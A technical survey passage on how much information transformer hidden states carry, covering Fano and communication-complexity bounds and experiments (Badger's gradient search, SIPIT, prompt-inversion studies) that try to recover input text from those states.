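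When a state has too few bits for its input, a decoder must make mistakes, and Fano's inequality gives a minimum rate. If δ is the probability that the decoder gets a token wrong, then

h(δ) + δ log₂(V − 1) ≥ H(X | S).

The left side is the most uncertainty compatible with an error rate of δ. Settling whether the decoder's answer is wrong takes h(δ) bits, which is never more than one. If it is wrong, settling which other token is right takes at most log₂(V − 1) bits.

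For T arbitrary tokens and a state of 65,536 bits, the missing information averages at least 16.97 − 65,536/T bits per token. Putting this into the inequality gives the lowest error rate any decoder could reach. For comparison, the last column shows a simple scheme in which the state stores about the first 3,860 tokens exactly and the decoder guesses the rest.

| Tokens in the input | Bits missing per token | Lowest possible error rate | Error rate of the simple scheme |
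|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | 2.4 | 11% | 14% |
| 5,000 | 3.9 | 19% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 10.4 | 56% | 61% |
| 20,000 | 13.7 | 76% | 81% |

The limit is close to what the simple scheme achieves, so Fano's inequality is quite tight for arbitrary tokens, but it is much weaker for ordinary text. With 3.7 bits of uncertainty per token and no state, it allows an error rate as low as 18%, yet nobody could guess 82% of the tokens in an unseen story. The bound is weak here because it is calculated as if a wrong guess left the whole vocabulary open. In real text, a few bits of uncertainty usually mean a choice between a handful of plausible words, and a guess among those is often wrong.

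For ordinary text, the decoder's loss is a better guide. Badger and Neligeorge estimate a text's entropy per token by dividing the size of the stored vector in bits by the number of tokens, then adding the loss per token that remains when a decoder uses the vector. On average, this sum cannot be less than the true entropy. A 65,536-bit vector for 30,000 tokens of fiction supplies at most 2.2 bits per token. If the text's true entropy is 3.7 bits per token, even a perfect decoder would have a loss of at least 1.5 bits per token.

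### What one attention layer can deliver

The bounds so far apply to a finished state. Attention, which has to bring in information from all the other tokens, is also limited at each layer. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) derive this limit from communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange to solve a problem when each of them knows only part of it.

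A prompt lists n facts such as "the mother of John is Helen", then n facts such as "Helen is a doctor", and finally asks for the profession of John's mother. The first list defines a function g from people to their mothers, and the second defines a function f from people to professions, so the answer is f(g(John)). The attention layer has to produce this answer at the position of "John" in the question.

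Let the layer have H attention heads, each with an output of m components, and let it calculate with p bits per number. Peng and colleagues prove that it cannot answer every such question correctly if

H(m + 1)p < n log₂ n.

In the proof, Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and Xavier has to give the answer. All three know x. Faye and Grace may send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can tell him g(x), and her message does not count toward the communication total. Faye doesn't know which value of f Xavier will need. There are n^n possible functions f, so if she sends fewer than n log₂ n bits, at least two of them produce the same message. Those two functions differ at some person z. If John's mother is z, Xavier cannot know which answer is right.

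An attention layer that solved the problem would give Faye a way to send too short a message. A head's output at the question is one weighted sum divided by another, and both sums run over tokens. They can therefore be split by owner:

output = (F + G + X) / (F′ + G′ + X′),

where F and F′ come from Faye's tokens, G and G′ from Grace's, and X and X′ from Xavier's. Faye can compute F and F′ by herself. F has m components and F′ is a single number, so she sends (m + 1)p bits for each head, and Xavier can finish the calculation. If the total is less than n log₂ n, the layer must sometimes fail.

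A layer with 32 heads of 128 components each, which matches a width of 4,096, has a budget of 32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048 bits at 16 bits per component. This is almost the same as the capacity of one state, because designers usually choose the number and size of the heads so that their product equals the width. The theorem rules out perfect answers once the lists contain more than about 5,300 people.

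Peng and colleagues also show that if the budget falls short by R bits and the functions are random, the layer is wrong with probability at least R/(3n log₂ n), or 17% for 10,000 people. The true minimum is higher. The shortfall is 6.7 bits per person, for which Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of 43%. A scheme that Peng and colleagues describe, in which Faye sends as many values of f as will fit, would be wrong about 50% of the time.

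This argument does not depend on function composition, since Xavier is given g(x). Peng and colleagues note that it applies equally to a prompt that lists many people's birthplaces and ends with "where was Einstein born?", if the answer must appear at the last token. A single layer has to move facts to the last token before that token's vector indicates that the question is about Einstein, so it would need to move all of them.

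The bound holds whatever code Faye uses, but a real attention head can only output a weighted sum, which Peng and colleagues consider a very poor way to encode a list of values. Real layers may therefore fail on much shorter lists.

### How many tokens a head can pick out

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, study a task closer to copying. Each position holds a vector and a list of q positions, and must output the average of the vectors at the listed positions. They prove that a single head can do this to within 1/(2q) only if mp > cq, for a fixed constant c, so the head's size must grow with q. For an input of N positions and vectors of fixed size, they also construct a head that succeeds with m of order q log N, so the lower bound is nearly exact.

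In this proof, Alice and Bob each have a string of q bits and want to know whether both strings have a 1 in the same position. Deciding this takes at least q bits of communication. Bob writes his bits into the input as +1 or −1, and puts a dummy value of −1 next to each. Alice lists which values to average, selecting Bob's value where her bit is 1 and the dummy where it is 0. The average is exactly −1 if the strings share no 1s, and at least 2/q higher if they do. To compute it with the attention layer, Bob needs only the query vector from Alice's position, which takes about mp bits to send. So mp can't be much less than q, or they could solve the problem with less communication than it requires.

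Sanford and colleagues use the same method on a task that involves three tokens at a time. The input is N whole numbers, and the layer must decide for each one whether it and two numbers from the list add up to a multiple of M. One layer cannot do this if mpH ≤ cN/log log N, for large N. A single head with three components is enough for the far easier task of checking for pairs. Because the constant c is unspecified, neither result gives a figure for a particular model.

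### What more layers change

The one-layer bounds depend on a position computing its query before it receives the information that determines what to look up. A second layer removes that obstacle. If one token can stand for a whole fact, the first layer can bring "Helen" to the question about John's mother, and the second can look up Helen's profession. Attention then has to move only one name and one profession instead of the whole list. Sanford and colleagues likewise show that two small layers can solve the restricted version of the three-number task used in their impossibility proof. They conjecture that the full task stays hard at any practical depth.

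Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, prove a bound for deeper models. Their task is a chain of L lookups, each of which needs the result of the one before. A model with L + 1 layers can solve it with very few parameters, while a model with L layers fails on prompts of n tokens if

Hmp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)).

This is a strong result about growth rates, but it does not meaningfully limit models at realistic sizes. For two layers, the exponent is 1/256, so a model with Hmp = 65,536 would provably fail only on prompts of at least 2^4096 tokens.

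*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) gives a much tighter limit for an idealised multi-layer transformer. If an input of 2N tokens is split into halves, then under certain conditions on the model, all of its states in the second half can be computed from the second half's tokens and just C log N bits about the first half, where C depends on the model but not on N. Copying the first half takes an amount of information that grows in proportion to N, so such a model could not copy a long enough first half. It also could not check whether two long halves are identical. Real transformers need not satisfy the conditions, so the limit may not apply to them.

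Depth can thus make better use of a position's capacity, because later layers can retrieve exactly the information they need. But the final state still has bd bits, regardless of the number of layers.

### How the ceiling grows with model size

Solving the earlier formula N ≈ 12Ld², where N is now the number of parameters and L the depth, for the width gives a ceiling of

bd ≈ b √(N / 12L).

At fixed depth, the limit on what one vector can carry grows as the square root of the parameter count, so raising the limit tenfold requires a hundred times as many parameters. If depth grows in proportion to width, it requires a thousand times as many. The limit for an attention layer grows in the same way, since it is roughly the width times the precision.

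Two released models at opposite ends of the Llama family show how slow this is:

| Model | Parameters | Width | Bits per state at 16 bits | Arbitrary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.23 billion | 2,048 | 32,768 | 1,930 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 16,384 | 262,144 | 15,450 |

The larger model has about 330 times the parameters, and its states have eight times the maximum capacity. If the two models had equal depth, the capacity ratio would have been about 18, but much of the increase in parameters went into extra layers. Adding parameters may also leave the maximum capacity unchanged. Scheibner and colleagues used OLMo 2 1B, which has 16 layers, and their own 1.7-billion-parameter model, which has 24. Both have a width of 2,048, so their states have the same maximum capacity.

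### Why trained models may store far less

A model could have a very high counting bound and still ignore every token but the last. In von Strauss's rounding test, some of the 100,000 texts shared a state at 4 bits per component, although a Llama-3.1-8B state has 16,384 bits at that precision and 17 bits would be enough to give each text its own label. Even the vectors that Kuratov and colleagues optimised to hold as much text as possible held far less than the counting bound allows.

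For this reason, the eightfold difference between the two Llama models does not predict recovery. If both use a small part of their capacity, the larger one could store no more than the smaller one, or much more than eight times as much.

In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how much information a trained model's states contain. They ran 262,144 texts through Llama 3.2 1B and took the states at positions 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024. For each layer and position, they trained a small network to compress the states into low-entropy binary codes and rebuild the states from those codes. The estimated entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, later and at higher values in deeper layers. Cho and colleagues conclude that each layer has a fixed bandwidth, beyond which it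 discards or distorts information about the input.

That conclusion needs some caution because the codes had 8,192 binary digits, so the method could not have registered more than a quarter of the 32,768 bits in a state. The method also measures all the variation in the states that the codes capture, whether or not it helps identify a token.

Another experiment by Cho and colleagues is harder to explain by limited capacity. They gave the model film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative, preceded by up to eight worked examples, and estimated the entropy of the state at the last token. The entropy fell as they added examples, even though the prompts became longer and more varied. They suggest that the model used the examples to identify the information the task required and suppressed the rest.

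## Recovering tokens when every position's state is available

A hidden state has far more capacity than it needs to represent its own token, so it might be possible to recover the whole text from the states at every position, one token from each. In early experiments by Badger, a gradient search succeeded on some large models but failed on small ones, which suggested that larger models represent their input more accurately. Later search methods recovered the text from small models too.

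### Searching for an input with gradients

Badger's method searches for an input that produces the same hidden states as the original text. The web page *Sentence Representation with Language Models* introduces the method, and *Masked Mixers for Language Generation and Retrieval* (Badger, 2024) describes it more formally. The search adjusts embeddings rather than tokens because embeddings are vectors of numbers that can change gradually, whereas there is no token halfway between "sky" and "sea". It converts the embeddings to tokens at the end.

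The investigator first runs the model on the original text and records O_l(e), the hidden states at all positions after layer l, where e stands for the text's embeddings. The search then starts from an array e_0 of the same shape, filled with random numbers that have a mean of ½ and a standard deviation of 1/20. Each step changes these numbers slightly so that the states they produce move closer to the recorded ones:

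e_{n+1} = e_n − η ∇‖O_l(e_n) − O_l(e)‖₁.

The expression ‖…‖₁ adds up the absolute differences over all components. The gradient ∇ is the direction in which this total rises fastest, so the search moves the opposite way. The step size η shrinks to a tenth of its starting value during the run. The model's weights stay fixed. In the 2024 paper, a run has 500 steps, a number Badger chose "somewhat arbitrarily".

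The last stage turns the final vectors into tokens. The embedding matrix W converts a list of V scores, one for each vocabulary entry, into a vector of d numbers. (For a real token, the list has a 1 at that token's entry and 0 everywhere else.) In the smallest GPT-2 model V is 50,257 and d is 768, so infinitely many lists give the same vector. The pseudo-inverse of the matrix, written W⁺, picks the list with the smallest sum of squares, and the method reads off the entry with the highest score:

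token = arg max W⁺(e_N − e_p).

Here e_N is the vector after the last step and e_p is the position vector, which the method subtracts if the model added one.

Suppose a vocabulary of three tokens has the embeddings a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (−1, −1), and the search ends at the vector (0.9, 0.2). The pseudo-inverse scores a at 0.53, b at −0.17 and c at −0.37, so the method returns token a even though the vector doesn't exactly match its embedding.

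Badger also needed a way to tell whether a search had run for long enough. He added a little random noise to the true embeddings, small enough that they usually still decoded to the right tokens, and called the result e′. A search passes the stopping test if its states are closer to the target than the states of this slightly disturbed text:

‖O_l(e_N) − O_l(e)‖₁ < ‖O_l(e′) − O_l(e)‖₁.

If a search passes but the tokens are wrong, Badger concludes that the layer's output does not identify the text. To check the method, he applied it to a small feedforward network designed to be invertible and recovered "This is a prompt sentence." within 60 steps.

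### What the search recovered from models of different sizes

These exploratory tests used a few short prompts, and most of the results are single reconstructions rather than averages. The smallest GPT-2 has about 117 million parameters and 12 layers. Before the model was trained, the search recovered "The sky is blue." after one layer in some runs of 1,000 steps, and more often in longer runs. After two layers, a typical result was "The sky is tragedies."

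Training made recovery worse. After a single layer of the trained model, the search passed the stopping test with gibberish made of odd vocabulary entries such as "srfAttach" and "PsyNetMessage". GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the series, has more than ten times as many parameters. The search matched its first layer in only about 20 steps, but the result was also gibberish, as it was at every greater depth Badger tried.

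The web page *Language Modeling and Discrete Encodings* extends the tests to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and to the first generation of Llama models. These are the reconstructions of "The sky is blue.", with each word and the full stop counted as one token:

| Model | Layers | Steps | Recovered text | Tokens correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 1 | 200 | The skyeton resp cease | 2 of 5 |
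| Llama 7B | 1 | 500 | The sky isYS2 | 3 of 5 |
| Llama 7B | 1 | 1,500 | The sky is blue2 | 4 of 5 |
| Llama 13B | 1 | 1,000 | the sky the blue | 2 of 5 |
| Llama 13B | 1 | 2,000 | The sky is blue' | 4 of 5 |
| Llama 13B | 2 | 2,000 | The sky is blue. | 5 of 5 |
| Llama 30B | 1 | 500 | The sky is blue, then a sentence marker | 4 of 5 |
| Llama 7B | 12 | not stated | havior skyichtetfiterson | 1 of 5 |
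| Llama 30B | 12 | not stated | The sky Stage blueInd | 3 of 5 |
| Llama 30B | 21 | not stated | Finally sky established blue instead | 2 of 5 |

Badger interprets this as support for the hypothesis that larger models transmit input information more accurately. The best evidence is that the 30-billion-parameter Llama did better than the 7-billion one at layer 12, but that layer is a fifth of the way through the larger model's 60 layers and more than a third of the way through the smaller model's 32. After one layer, the search recovered at least four out of five tokens from each of the three Llama models if it ran for long enough.

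The models also differ in much more than size. GPT-2 and Llama, for example, have different vocabularies and training data. Badger's 2024 paper also doesn't fit the trend very well, because it describes both the 7 and 70 billion parameter Llama-2 models as relatively inaccurate in all but the first few layers.

In the Llama 13B rows, the search recovered one more correct token after 2,000 steps from the second layer's states than from the first layer's. By the data-processing inequality, the second layer's states cannot contain more information about the text than the first layer's, so the difference must have come from the search.

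### Matching the state without finding the text

A search over continuous values can match the target states exactly and still return the wrong tokens. For example, if a layer squares its input, three tokens with the values 1, 2 and 3 have the states 1, 4 and 9, so each state identifies its token. If the target state is 4 and the search starts below zero, it will end at −2, which matches the target exactly. But the nearest token to −2 is 1, so the search returns 1 instead of 2. Testing the three tokens one by one would have found the right one.

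A model may give different states to all real texts and still give almost the same states to a real text and to some array of numbers that doesn't correspond to any text. The stopping test checks the array rather than the tokens decoded from it.

Some of Badger's own results look like this kind of failure. In one run on the trained GPT-2, he started the search from a mixture that was 99.9% the correct embeddings. After 1,000 steps the search had passed the stopping test, but it had moved away from the correct embeddings and its result decoded to gibberish.

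In another test, on the first layer of the trained GPT-2, he limited the final decoding to the tokens of "The sky is blue.", and the search put all of them in the right order. With five tokens and five positions, a random guess would do that once in 3,125 attempts, so the vector the search found did contain information about the text. When he allowed the words of a slightly longer sentence, the search returned "day or day blue or", even after 20,000 steps.

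The outcome also depends on what the search adjusts and how it measures distance. Badger tried a version that adjusts the list of vocabulary scores instead of the embeddings. With the same distance measure as before, it failed on the first layer of both Llama 7B and Llama 30B. With a measure based on the angle between the states, the search recovered "This is hasta prompt sentence" from Llama 7B, with one word wrong. Changing the distance measure therefore mattered more here than a fourfold difference in model size.

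Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, reached a similar diagnosis. They studied systems in which several computers each run part of a model and pass the hidden states along, which lets one participant try to reconstruct another's prompt. On Llama 7B, a plain gradient search over embeddings ended far from the true ones, because many meaningless inputs produce states close to the target. An older method that adjusts vocabulary scores did even worse, with a token accuracy of 0.4% after four layers and zero after eight. Qu and colleagues attributed this to the softmax that turns scores into a choice of token, because gradients almost vanish when they pass through it.

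The same caution applies to a comparison in Badger's 2024 paper. His search recovered little or nothing from the last layer of small transformers trained on children's stories, but almost everything from untrained masked mixers, which replace attention with fixed learned weights between positions. He takes this as evidence that attention discards information. It could also mean that gradient search works better on models that combine positions more simply.

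### Removing components from the state

One of Badger's experiments seems to measure capacity directly. He ran the search on Llama 7B, whose states have 4,096 components, using only the first k of them. For the prompt "Mario the man versus Mario the idea", the search recovered every token with k = 2,202 and none with k = 2,201.

With the feedforward networks removed, leaving only attention, the threshold was 2,083 components. The number of components appeared to matter more than which ones were used. Components 1,001 to 3,083, also 2,083 in total, were enough, but the 1,083 components from 1,001 to 2,083 were not.

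Badger calls this result "a true bandwidth phenomenon" and compares it to a noisy communication channel. In Shannon's theory, messages sent at a rate below the channel's capacity can get through almost without error, but errors become unavoidable above it.

A limit on stored information is unlikely. Llama 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000, so identifying a token takes about 15 bits. Each position has its own 2,201 components, which can hold about 35,000 bits at 16 bits each. Moreover, Shannon's sharp threshold applies to long messages in a code designed for the channel, and the experiment uses no such code.

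The search itself may explain the threshold better. It has to find 4,096 numbers at each position, but the retained components impose at most 2,202 conditions, so a huge number of embeddings would match equally well on either side of the threshold. If the layer were linear, gradient descent would correct only the part of the vector that affects the retained components and leave the rest at its random starting values. With about half the components, the final vector would be roughly half correct and half noise, and decoding could succeed or fail. This would explain why the number of components matters more than which ones are kept. It doesn't explain why all the tokens fail together, though a search that stops converging could cause that.

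A direct check would be to keep the 2,201 components and test real tokens against them one at a time. If only the correct token matched at each position, the optimiser would be what limited recovery. This result comes from one prompt on one model, so the experiment would have to be repeated at several widths to provide any evidence about the effect of model size.

### Recovering tokens in order with SIPIT

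Nikolaou and colleagues designed their algorithm, SIPIT (Sequential Inverse Prompt via Iterative Updates), around checks of this kind. It is the left-to-right search from the earlier example with the tokens a, b and c. At position t, it appends a candidate token v to the prefix that it has already recovered, runs the model up to the chosen layer and accepts v if

‖h_t(prefix, v) − h_t‖ ≤ ε,

where h_t is the observed state and ε is a small tolerance.

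The worst case of T × V trials is about a million for a 20-token prompt to GPT-2. Gradients make the search much shorter. SIPIT keeps a trial embedding, moves it a step towards a better match, tests the nearest token it has not yet ruled out, and repeats. The gradients affect only the order in which it tries the tokens, so a poor gradient slows the search but does not produce a wrong answer.

SIPIT also tolerates some error in the observed states. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the states that any two different tokens would produce after the same prefix. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT still recovers the text if the error at every position is smaller than Δ/2, because the observed state is then closer to the correct token's state than to any other token's.

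They tested it on three models:

| Model | Prompts | Tokens in each | Token accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 100 | 20 | 100% | 28 seconds |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit weights | 50 | 10 | 100% | 112 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit weights | 50 | 10 | 100% | 549 seconds |

Ten of the GPT-2 prompts were random sequences of tokens, so the predictability of English could not help with those. Trying tokens in random order on the same model also recovered everything, but took more than an hour per prompt. HardPrompts, an older gradient method, took even longer and recovered nothing. In Mistral and Llama, SIPIT had to try only about 0.2% of the vocabulary, or roughly 60 tokens for Mistral and 270 for Llama. The running time rose only slightly between the first layer and the last.

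Left-to-right order alone does not explain this success. Badger also tried recovering one position at a time, on an untrained model, and got "Pegasus quarantine Sunshine viral Dip" for "The sky is blue." SIPIT always continues from a token it has checked, whereas Badger used each optimised vector as the prefix for the next position without checking it or replacing it with a real token, so any error carried over.

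SIPIT's perfect score on GPT-2 small means that the model's states must have identified their self tokens, even though Badger's search recovered only gibberish from the same model after one layer. The score does not show that a simple decoder could read those tokens, or that the states at later positions hold them.

### Near misses in GPT-2 small

In July 2026, Słowikowski and Majewski reported a search that shares features with both methods. It recovers one position at a time from a known prefix, as SIPIT does, but lets the embedding move freely and chooses a token only at the end, as Badger's does. To choose the token, it tests those whose embeddings are nearest to the final vector, closest first, until one reproduces the observed state. If none does, it uses the nearest.

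They worked with the last layer of GPT-2 small and 10-token prompts from a large collection of web text. The results depended heavily on how much searching they allowed:

| Steps per position | Candidates tested | Prompts | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | up to 100 | 100 | 35.0% |
| 1,000 | up to 2,000 | 450 | 66.9% |
| 2,000 | up to 10,000 | 200 | 97.5% |

Słowikowski and Majewski credit the rise from 66.9% to 97.5% to the larger number of candidates, but the number of steps also doubled. In a separate test with the candidates held at 2,000, extra steps alone raised exact match from about 14% to 84%. On a shared set of 100 prompts, the second setting scored 73%, the third 96% and SIPIT 100%. SIPIT was also the fastest, taking 0.65 seconds per token compared with 17.8 and 30.6 for the other two.

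The errors in the second setting were mostly in common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Of the 542 wrongly recovered tokens, 417 had a leading space, which GPT-2 uses at the start of a word. Frequency accounts for some of this, because most words in ordinary text begin with such a token and "the" is common in English. But Słowikowski and Majewski also report that names, technical terms and digits were almost never wrong. They attribute the errors to the embeddings of common words lying very close together, so that a small error in the final vector is enough to make another token the nearest. Qu and colleagues noticed the same difficulty with "of" and punctuation in much larger models.

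The 542 errors are about 12% of the tokens. If errors had been independent, 28% of the prompts would have had none, but 67% did. Errors cluster because a wrong token becomes part of the prefix and disrupts the search at later positions. Some of the common words on the list may therefore have been recovered incorrectly only because an earlier word was.

These failures happened because the search stopped too early or tried the wrong candidates, not because the states were ambiguous. Słowikowski and Majewski measured how closely each chosen token reproduced the observed state. For prompts that they recovered exactly, the total mismatch stayed around 10⁻¹¹. For the others, it jumped at the first wrong token and was about ten orders of magnitude larger by the end. The wrong tokens therefore did not fit the states, and an attacker could tell that the reconstruction had failed without knowing the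 original text.

### Better searches on larger models

Large models give very different results with different methods too. Qu and colleagues improved on the plain gradient search by adding a penalty for vectors that are far from every real token:

minimise ‖F(v) − A‖² + λ Σ_i min_t ‖v_i − E(t)‖².

F denotes the model's layers, A the observed states, v_i the trial embedding at position i, and E(t) the embedding of token t. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the squaring example, the penalty would be high for −2, because no token has a value near it. A second stage goes through the positions in order and tests real tokens, as SIPIT does. Its candidates come from the nearest embeddings and a separate language model's suggestions, and it keeps the one that fits the observed state best.

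On airline reviews given to Llama-65B, this method recovered 88.4% of the tokens from states three quarters of the way through the model. The best earlier method tested, a trained decoder, recovered 22.8% under the same conditions. From the lower figure alone, one might wrongly conclude that the model's deeper layers lose most of their input.

Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, found a similar gap between two gradient searches at the same layer. They tested both on Llama-2-7B, using 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens. One search adjusts the embeddings directly, as Badger's does. The other builds each embedding from a fixed set of basis vectors and limits the size of their weights. After eight layers, the direct search had an exact match of 6% and the other had 48%. The gradients in the direct search had grown to around 10¹², which makes sensible steps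 almost impossible. The second search's exact match fell to 32% after 16 layers and 4% after all 32.

Dong and colleagues are among the few who tried the same search on a small and a large model. They took long prompts about mental health and compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model with the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3. Their score, F1, measures how many tokens the two texts share:

| Model | Learning rate | Basis vectors | F1 |
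|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.0005 | standard | 78.5 |
| 70B | 0.0005 | standard | 88.3 |
| 8B | 0.0001 | standard | 90.6 |
| 8B | 0.0005 | alternative | 95.0 |

With identical settings, the larger model scores ten points higher. Dong and colleagues suggest that its states may retain more information because they are twice as wide. But either a lower learning rate or a different set of basis vectors raises the smaller model's score above the larger model's. The 70B model's score also has a standard error of about five points. The two models come from different Llama releases, so differences in training may account for part of the gap.

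Training can greatly affect exact recovery even when model size is the same. Dong and colleagues also tested two 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on the same coding prompts. They recovered 13% of the prompts exactly from the general version and 64% from the version specialised for code. Token F1 was about 99 for both, so the gap in exact matches came from a small number of wrong tokens in long prompts.

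The most direct evidence for the smaller models comes from *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, in which Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025) trained a classifier to identify each input token from the hidden state at its position alone. The classifier's accuracy was above 90% across the layers of GPT-2, Llama-3.2 and Phi-3.5. On a GPT-2 model of width 1,280, it identified 98% of the tokens in Wikipedia text after 32 layers.

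They explain this with a pair of sentences that differ in one word, "dog" or "cat". After the first layer, the states differed much more at that word than at any word after it, so the self token affects a state far more than the earlier tokens do. States with the same self token form clusters, and the classifier learns the shapes of those clusters. A simpler method had one labelled example per token and chose the nearest. Its accuracy fell from 77% after two layers to 11% after thirty, but the classifier's results indicate that this decline was not due to a loss of information. The classifier's own accuracy dropped to 61% on a set of questions and answers in which about a quarter of the tokens had never appeared in its training data.

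### What a controlled comparison of sizes would need

Small models do represent their self tokens, so at least part of the size effect in Badger's results came from his search. Larger models may have been easier to search, perhaps because of how they were built and trained, without containing more information about the text. Słowikowski and Majewski leave open whether size makes inversion easier or harder. They note that a larger model might spread its token embeddings further apart or pack them into denser clusters.

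A fair test would use several sizes from one family, with the same vocabulary, training data and numerical precision. It would use hundreds of prompts, including some made of random tokens, and compare the models both at the same layer number and at the same fraction of their depth. The experimenter would also have to tune the search separately for each model, because Dong and colleagues' results show that the same settings do not work equally well for every model. Badger's stopping test has a related problem: it adds the same amount of noise to every model's embeddings, which disturbs embeddings with small components more.

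The experimenter would then need to diagnose each failure, which is easy because the original text is known. If the true token fits the observed state better than the recovered one, the search failed. If both fit equally well, the state is ambiguous at that precision. Badger's comparisons across model sizes do not distinguish between these cases.

Even then, exact match might not distinguish the models, because SIPIT already scored 100% on GPT-2 small and on models some sixty times larger. It would be more informative to measure how much noise can be added to the states before recovery fails, which depends on the gap Δ in the SIPIT theorem. Qu and colleagues tried something like this as a defence against their own attack. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the states and still recovered 79.5% of the tokens. A comparison across model sizes would have to scale the noise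 to the typical length of the states, as von Strauss did with distances.

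## Recovering a token whose own state is hidden

Searches such as SIPIT recover each token mainly from the state at its own position, so their success does not show how much information attention moves between positions. A more direct test is to hide a token's state and try to recover the token from the other states. Badger ran this test on trained Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The search often recovered the tokens at visible positions but never the hidden first token. He concluded that attention in trained transformers transfers too little information to identify tokens at other positions. But hiding a state makes the search much harder, so a failed search is weak evidence about what the remaining states contain.

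### How the test works

The test uses the same gradient search as before, except that the investigator discards the recorded states at the first k positions. The search still adjusts the embeddings at all positions, including the hidden ones, but tries to match only the states that remain:

minimise Σ ‖h_i(e) − h_i‖, summing over positions i > k.

Here h_i is the recorded state at position i, and h_i(e) is the state that the trial embeddings e produce there. If the embedding at a hidden position decodes to the right token, the later states probably contained information about that token.

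The hidden positions come first because, under causal attention, only later states can contain information about a token whose own state is hidden.

### Trained models of different sizes

These reconstructions all come from the first layer:

| Model | States hidden | Original | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | first 2 | The sky is blue. | masterlex is blue2 |
| Llama 7B | first 3 | The sky is red or blue depending on the time of day. | XI Macdet red or blue depending on the time of day. |
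| Mistral 7B | first | Mario the man versus the idea | agenteli man versusPEGнал |
| Llama 13B | first | This is a prompt sentence | 作 is a prompt sentence |
| Llama 30B | first | Mario the man versus mario the idea | 'rell The man versus mario The idea |
| Llama 65B | first | Mario the man versus Mario the idea | absorF man versus Mario The idea |
| Llama-2 70B | first | Mario the idea versus the man | Priceww idea versusww man |

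The 13B run, the 30B run and the longer 7B run recovered every visible word, ignoring capitalization, but no run recovered a hidden word. In a pair of runs on Llama 13B, hiding the first state changed only one token of the result, from "Mario" to "depois" (Portuguese for "afterwards").

Changing the distance measure did not help. Badger tried the sum of absolute differences, the angle between states and, on Llama 7B, a combination of the two. He used the angle for the longer 7B run and the 13B pair. He also checked lower-ranked candidates for the hidden position, but on Llama 65B, none of the five highest-scoring tokens for the start of "The sky is blue." was "The".

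In one run, he limited the final decoding to the words of a single sentence, about twenty in all, and "The sky is blue" came back as "size sky is blue". An exact match was impossible because those words included "the" but not the capitalised "The", which is a different token.

The search did no better at deeper layers. With the first state hidden after eight layers of Llama 30B, it turned "This is a prompt sentence." into "delta Gray wer prompt sentenceInd". But its failure to find the hidden token at that depth is not very informative, because it also got tokens wrong there when no states were hidden. For example, it turned "Mario the man versus Mario the idea" into "Mario Inside man versus Mario Fund Mor".

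Some wrong answers recur across prompts. On Llama 30B, the search put "quietly" in the first position for both "The sky is blue." and "Blue is the sky." On Llama 7B, the fragment "lex" appeared among the hidden positions for three different prompts. The tokens recovered at hidden positions therefore seem to depend very little on the actual tokens there. The later states may contain almost no trace of the hidden token, or the search may have hardly moved the hidden embedding from its starting point. Decoding the starting vectors would help distinguish these explanations, since "quietly" might already have been there.

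### Why matching the visible states is not enough

Counting the unknowns shows why the second explanation is plausible. For a seven-token prompt, the search on Llama 7B must find 7 × 4,096 = 28,672 embedding components. With one state hidden, it has only 6 × 4,096 = 24,576 numbers to match. Because there are 4,096 more unknowns than numbers to match, many different arrays of embeddings will typically match the visible states exactly, however much information attention transfers. A wider model has the same problem, because both counts grow in proportion to the width.

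In the toy model from the first section, the tokens a, b and c are worth 1, 2 and 3. Suppose the input is "c b" and only the second state, 2 + 3/1,000 = 2.003, is visible. A gradient search that starts with both values at 0.5 moves the second value a thousand times as far as the first, because the second affects the state a thousand times as strongly. The search ends at 0.5015 and 2.0025. These values reproduce 2.003, but the nearest tokens are a and b, so the search returns "a b".

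It would also return "a b" if the input were "b b", just as "quietly" appeared for two different prompts. But testing real tokens would have identified the first token every time.

Some models restrict the search further. In the first layer, a hidden token can affect later positions only through its key and value vectors. Mistral 7B and Llama-2 70B save memory by sharing keys and values among groups of attention heads, so each of these vectors has only 1,024 components per layer in both models, although Llama-2 70B is twice as wide. At least three quarters of the directions in Llama-2 70B's 8,192-dimensional embedding space therefore have no effect on any visible state, and no gradient search could recover that part of the embedding. Either vector alone still has more than enough components to distinguish 32,000 tokens.

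### Untrained blocks of different widths

Badger had seen small models fail to represent even their self tokens while larger ones succeeded, so he wondered whether a search for non-self tokens might fail only because the model was too small. To test this, he built single transformer layers with random weights, including one as wide as Llama-2 70B.

At a width of 8,192, the search recovered some hidden tokens. With the first three states hidden, it returned "Mario the man versus Mario the idea" as "Mario the thecenwijні the", with the first two tokens in the right places. With only the last state visible, it returned "versus census thegg canad Marioárt", which contains three of the four distinct words at the hidden positions, though none in its original place. Random guesses from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would almost never match this many words.

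Badger estimates that the search could find hidden tokens in about one in five random initialisations at width 4,096 and more than four in five at width 8,192. He does not give the number of trials.

These runs had no causal mask, so every position could attend to every other. In a single layer, a mask would not change the last state, the only one used in one of the runs, because the last position attends to the whole input either way. At the other visible positions, the missing mask removes a clue to word order. With a mask, the second state would depend only on the first two tokens, but without one it depends on all seven. Rotary encodings also don't change the values that attention averages, so it may be easier to recover which tokens are present than where they were.

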